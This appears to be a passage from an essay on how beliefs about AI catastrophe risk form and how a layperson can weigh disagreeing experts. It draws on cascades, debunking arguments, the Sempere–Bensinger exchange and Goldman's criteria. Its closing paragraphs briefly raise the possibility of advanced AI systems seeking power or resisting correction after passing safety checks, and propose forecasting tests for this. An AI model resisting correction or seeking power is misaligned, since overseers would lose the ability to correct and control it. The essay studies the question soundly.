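Imagine a hundred researchers who have to say in turn whether a claim is true, starting from even odds. Each has a private clue that is right two times out of three. The first researcher follows her clue, and so does the next. If these two give the same answer, the third researcher should join them even if her own clue points the other way, since two clues outweigh one. The others then can't learn anything about her clue from her answer, so the fourth researcher is in the same position, as is everyone after her. (If the first two disagree, their answers cancel out and the process starts again.) Almost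 all the researchers end up giving the same answer on the basis of two clues, which justify odds of only 4 to 1, so they are wrong one time in five.

A cascade is a case of informational influence, because people in it follow others for information rather than to fit in. One remedy is to collect opinions before people hear each other's. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters first made their estimates alone, though they had already encountered other people's views before it began. Another remedy is to share reasons as well as conclusions. Researchers who publish long arguments do this, so cascades should be rarer among them than among people who share only their probability estimates.

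Cascades can also collapse quickly. In this example, public news that favoured the opposite answer by 4 to 1 would return the group to even odds, and people would start following their own clues again. If a community's opinion on AI risk came from a cascade, we would expect it to be nearly unanimous and then change suddenly. The camps in the long debates don't look like this, since individual estimates within each camp varied widely and hardly moved.

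### "You only believe that because someone lent you a book"

A more radical challenge is that the chance origin of a belief undermines it directly. Philosophers call this a debunking argument. Applied to Ruth, the hospital statistician who put the risk at 30% after a colleague lent her a book, it has three premises:

1. Chance exposure explains her belief. She thinks AI is dangerous because a colleague happened to lend her the book.
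2. Chance exposure does not track the truth. The colleague would have lent her the book, and she would have believed it, whether or not AI was dangerous.
3. A belief loses its support once the believer learns that she would hold it whether or not it was true.

If all three are right, Ruth should give up her 30%. Similarly, someone who learns that her kitchen thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees no longer has a reason to think the kitchen is at 20 degrees.

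The political philosopher G. A. Cohen worried about a case of this kind in his own life. He had studied at Oxford and accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on the world. He noticed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it, and he could not believe this was an accident. Cohen had arguments for his view, but so did the Harvard philosophers, and he admitted that he would probably have found theirs convincing if he had studied at Harvard. He had a similar worry about his politics, because he had grown up in a communist family and remained an egalitarian.

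#### Does exposure explain the belief?

"Because" can introduce a cause or a reason. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of believing that a friend's baby is a boy because one remembers that his name is Owen. The memory both helps to cause the belief and is a good ground for it. In Ruth's case, the loan of the book helped to cause her belief but is not a ground for it. The arguments in the book also helped to cause her belief, and they may be good grounds. Someone who tells Ruth that she *just* believes it because of the loan is claiming that the arguments did not contribute to her belief.

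Ruth can reply that the loan explains why she considered the question, but not what she concluded. This is a good reply if people with the same exposure reach different conclusions, and they often do, as they did in Arthur's workshop.

But the reply doesn't help much in Cohen's case, because students at both universities had considered the question, and where they studied predicted their answer. Similarly, in the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was twice as high among researchers with a first degree from Asia as among those with one from Europe or North America. People's exposure to the arguments is also usually one-sided. A reader who sees only the case for danger may judge every page of it fairly and still reach a different estimate from someone who also saw the objections, so her choice of book partly explains her conclusion.

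#### Does exposure track the truth?

Coming across evidence by luck does not in itself count against a belief. The important question is whether the source would have said something different if the facts had been different. For example, a woman at a wedding may happen to sit next to a dermatologist, who notices a mole on her arm and tells her to have it checked. She would not have learned this at another table, but her belief that the mole needs attention is well founded because the dermatologist would not have said so about a harmless freckle.

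For Ruth, this means asking whether the book would have been written, and whether she would have found it convincing, if AI were not dangerous. Mistaken books are often published and read, so being lent this one is weak evidence that AI is dangerous. Whether her belief is reliable therefore depends mostly on her own judgement. If she would have noticed bad arguments, her belief tracks the truth to some extent. Readers in AI Impacts' poll reacted almost as strongly to an irrelevant text about music as to some real arguments, which gives little reason to trust such judgements. But they spent only minutes on it, and a trained statistician who reads a whole book and then looks for replies may do much better.

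#### Should she then give up the belief?

If a chance origin were enough to remove a belief's support, very few beliefs would still be supported. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because they were born after Copernicus and a teacher told them so. They would have believed otherwise in 1200, but that is no reason for them to be less confident now, because there is good evidence for the belief and the teacher passed on what it shows.

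One could try to rescue the premise with a rule about causes, such as that a belief is rational only if good reasons caused it. *Against causal conditions* (2025) finds counterexamples to a range of such rules. The paper does arrive at a rule that survives its test cases, but that rule doesn't serve the purposes philosophers wanted one for. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a social cause makes a belief irrational whatever evidence the person now has. Ruth, for example, may have started to worry because she liked her colleague, and have found strong arguments since.

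It is easier to defend the weaker premise that learning where a belief came from can reveal that the evidence for it is poorer than it seemed. Ruth may realise that every book on her shelf came from the same three people, or that equally careful people with other colleagues put the risk at 1%. Either discovery is a reason to be less confident and to read something by a critic. How much less confident she should be depends on what she discovers, and she may not need to lower her confidence at all if she has already read the best critics.

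It is also unclear what Ruth should believe if she discards her 30%. She could return to what she thought before she opened the book, which might be 3% or no estimate at all, but that view may also have had a social origin, such as working with colleagues who never mentioned the subject. A sceptic who learned at graduate school that only cranks worry about AI faces the same argument about his 0.1%. Debunking both beliefs doesn't leave a neutral number they can agree on.

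### Who looks for the arguments

Selection can affect which arguments exist as well as who believes them. In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere argued that more effort goes into finding arguments for AI risk than into finding arguments against it. He pointed out that Rob Bensinger worked in research communications at MIRI, while no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paid anyone to show that MIRI was wrong. Sempere thought this was one reason to distrust very high estimates, such as a 70% or 80% chance of catastrophe within our lifetimes.

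Bensinger replied that we would also expect to see many arguments for a claim if it were visibly correct. To discount the arguments, one needs to explain why these people would argue for the claim even if it were false. He didn't think money or status could explain MIRI's position. By his account, MIRI began among technology enthusiasts as an attempt to build advanced AI as fast as possible. It became worried after Yudkowsky examined his own assumption that all would go well, and partly as a result it lost its first big donor, Peter Thiel. This history comes from a MIRI employee, but if it is accurate, the simplest account of MIRI's incentives would have led us to expect it to stay optimistic.

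He also thought that people in other groups have incentives to favor different views. Machine learning researchers have financial and social reasons to say that their work is safe, and they far outnumber people in AI safety. Journalists can attract readers with stories of either miracles or disasters. In effective altruism, he suggested, worrying about AI made people look like cranks around 2010, but by 2023 the comfortable position was a medium estimate of the risk, high enough to agree with the main funders and lower than MIRI's. Overall, he guessed that intellectuals produce somewhat more arguments against AI risk than for it.

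Bensinger concluded that an uneven supply of arguments slows research but doesn't make it hopeless. The debate has been public for decades, so a reader can spend a few more minutes looking up the objections and then judge them on their merits.

This is a good answer to anyone who wants to dismiss the case for AI risk without reading it, but a weaker answer to Sempere, because a reader can't judge an objection that nobody has worked out. Suppose each side has 20 good arguments, and people have found 15 of the arguments for danger and 5 of those against. A reader who judges all 20 known arguments perfectly will still see a lopsided case. She could adjust for how hard each side has looked, but she would have to guess how hard that was.

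The supply of objections has probably improved since 2023. Thorstad and Tarsney, for example, have published detailed criticisms of the argument from instrumental convergence. The two groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate also largely agreed on the best arguments on each side, which suggests that a diligent reader can find the main known objections. But people who have found the same objections still disagree about them. Trammell's random error can therefore still affect a reader who follows Bensinger's advice, because the advice relies on her own judgement, and looking up more arguments doesn't correct a mistake in how she weighs them.

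#### What weak rebuttals show

The poor quality of critics' replies helped convince Raymond Arnold, who comments as Raemon. That can be a sensible inference, because a claim becomes more likely when able people try hard to refute it and fail.

How much a failed rebuttal tells us about AI risk depends on who attempted it and how hard they tried. In Trammell's model, most doubters leave without writing anything, and the few who publish a reply may not be the best of them. An economist who spends an afternoon on a blog post about AI could easily miss the point, whether or not AI is dangerous. Noosphere89 makes a similar argument in reply to Arnold, accepting that bad rebuttals are some evidence but arguing that selection limits how much anyone can learn from them. Sceptics who have studied the subject for eighty hours and can state the other side's best arguments are a much better test, and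 their continued doubt should count for more than a careless post. Likewise, a sceptic put off by a careless warning about AI should look for a careful one.

### Choosing between experts

Arnold was judging arguments partly by how well people defended them. A layperson often can't do much more than that. Goldman discusses five kinds of evidence a layperson could use to choose between two experts who disagree: how well they argue, how many other experts agree with them, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

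He also separates two senses of "expert". In the strong sense, an expert has many true beliefs about the main questions in a field and can work out the answers to new ones. In the weak sense, an expert need only know the evidence and what others have said about it. Familiarity with AI safety makes someone an expert in the weak sense. Nobody can yet tell who is an expert on AI catastrophe in the strong sense, because that depends on who is right.

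#### Arguments

A layperson usually can't check the technical claims two experts make in an argument, but she may notice that one answers every point while the other keeps leaving points unanswered. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and treats it as an indirect sign of greater expertise. He warns that quick, smooth answers are a much less reliable sign, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses can produce them.

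A layperson can use this test for AI risk, but it doesn't separate the most careful people. Both groups in the 2023 debate understood and answered each other's arguments, and neither won. The test is better at ruling out people who haven't engaged at all, such as a critic who says that a chatbot can't pull its own trigger, or a campaigner who has no reply when asked how an AI would get hold of a factory. Even then, the layperson needs to understand enough to recognise a real answer.

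#### Numbers and credentials

A layperson can count experts, but the result depends on which ones she counts. AI researchers, superforecasters and safety researchers give very different estimates, and people within each group get their opinions partly from one another. She might reasonably treat each group as a few independent opinions instead of hundreds, and give more weight to agreement between people with different training and employers. Many AI researchers outside the safety community put the risk at 5% or more, which is useful evidence that the concern is not confined to people who met it through one social network, though it doesn't establish whether 5% is right.

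Credentials are easy to check but do little to settle disagreements about AI risk. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award, yet they disagree about the risk. Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement by other experts, because a university awards a degree to people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers basic. A doctorate in machine learning therefore certifies technical expertise, and a superforecaster's record shows skill at short-term prediction, but no institution can certify anyone's ability to predict an unprecedented catastrophe.

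#### Interests

Interests are often the easiest thing for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues' 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. In that study, 38% of the reports with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference could be partly due to which drugs each kind of sponsor chose to study, but it is large enough to make a reader cautious.

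AI companies profit if the public considers their products safe, while safety organisations depend on donors who consider those products dangerous. Statements are most informative when they go against the speaker's interests. Hinton gave up a job at Google, and Bengio questioned the value of his own life's work. A sceptic inside an AI safety organisation who told her funders that the risk was tiny would deserve similar attention. Warnings from company executives are harder to interpret, because saying that a product could be dangerous also advertises how powerful it is.

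A bias that a whole field shares is harder to detect. Goldman mentions research communities that exaggerate the strength of their findings to outsiders to win funding. If everyone in a field has the same incentive, consulting a second expert from that field won't help. A layperson would have to ask someone in a neighbouring field, but that person may compete for the same money.

#### Track records

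Goldman suggests that past accuracy may be the best evidence a layperson can get. Using it doesn't require expertise, because claims that only an expert could make in advance often become easy for anyone to check later. His example is a predicted eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, which people can't verify today without astronomy but which anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check on that day.

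No forecast of an existential catastrophe from AI can yet pass or fail such a test. Most of the deadlines are decades away, and if the most worried people are right, nobody may survive to check the forecasts. A year without a catastrophe is also very weak evidence about which side is right, because even someone who thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe by 2100, spread evenly over 75 years, would put the chance of no catastrophe in any particular year at about 99.7%.

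A layperson can still look at predictions about the steps that would lead to catastrophe. The superforecasters' record on AI progress is a reason to trust them less about its speed, but not about whether advanced systems will seek power. A better test would be to predict the disputed steps, such as whether systems that pass a given set of safety checks later resist correction in real use. Both sides would need to write down beforehand how likely they think each result is and how much it would change their estimate of the chance of catastrophe.
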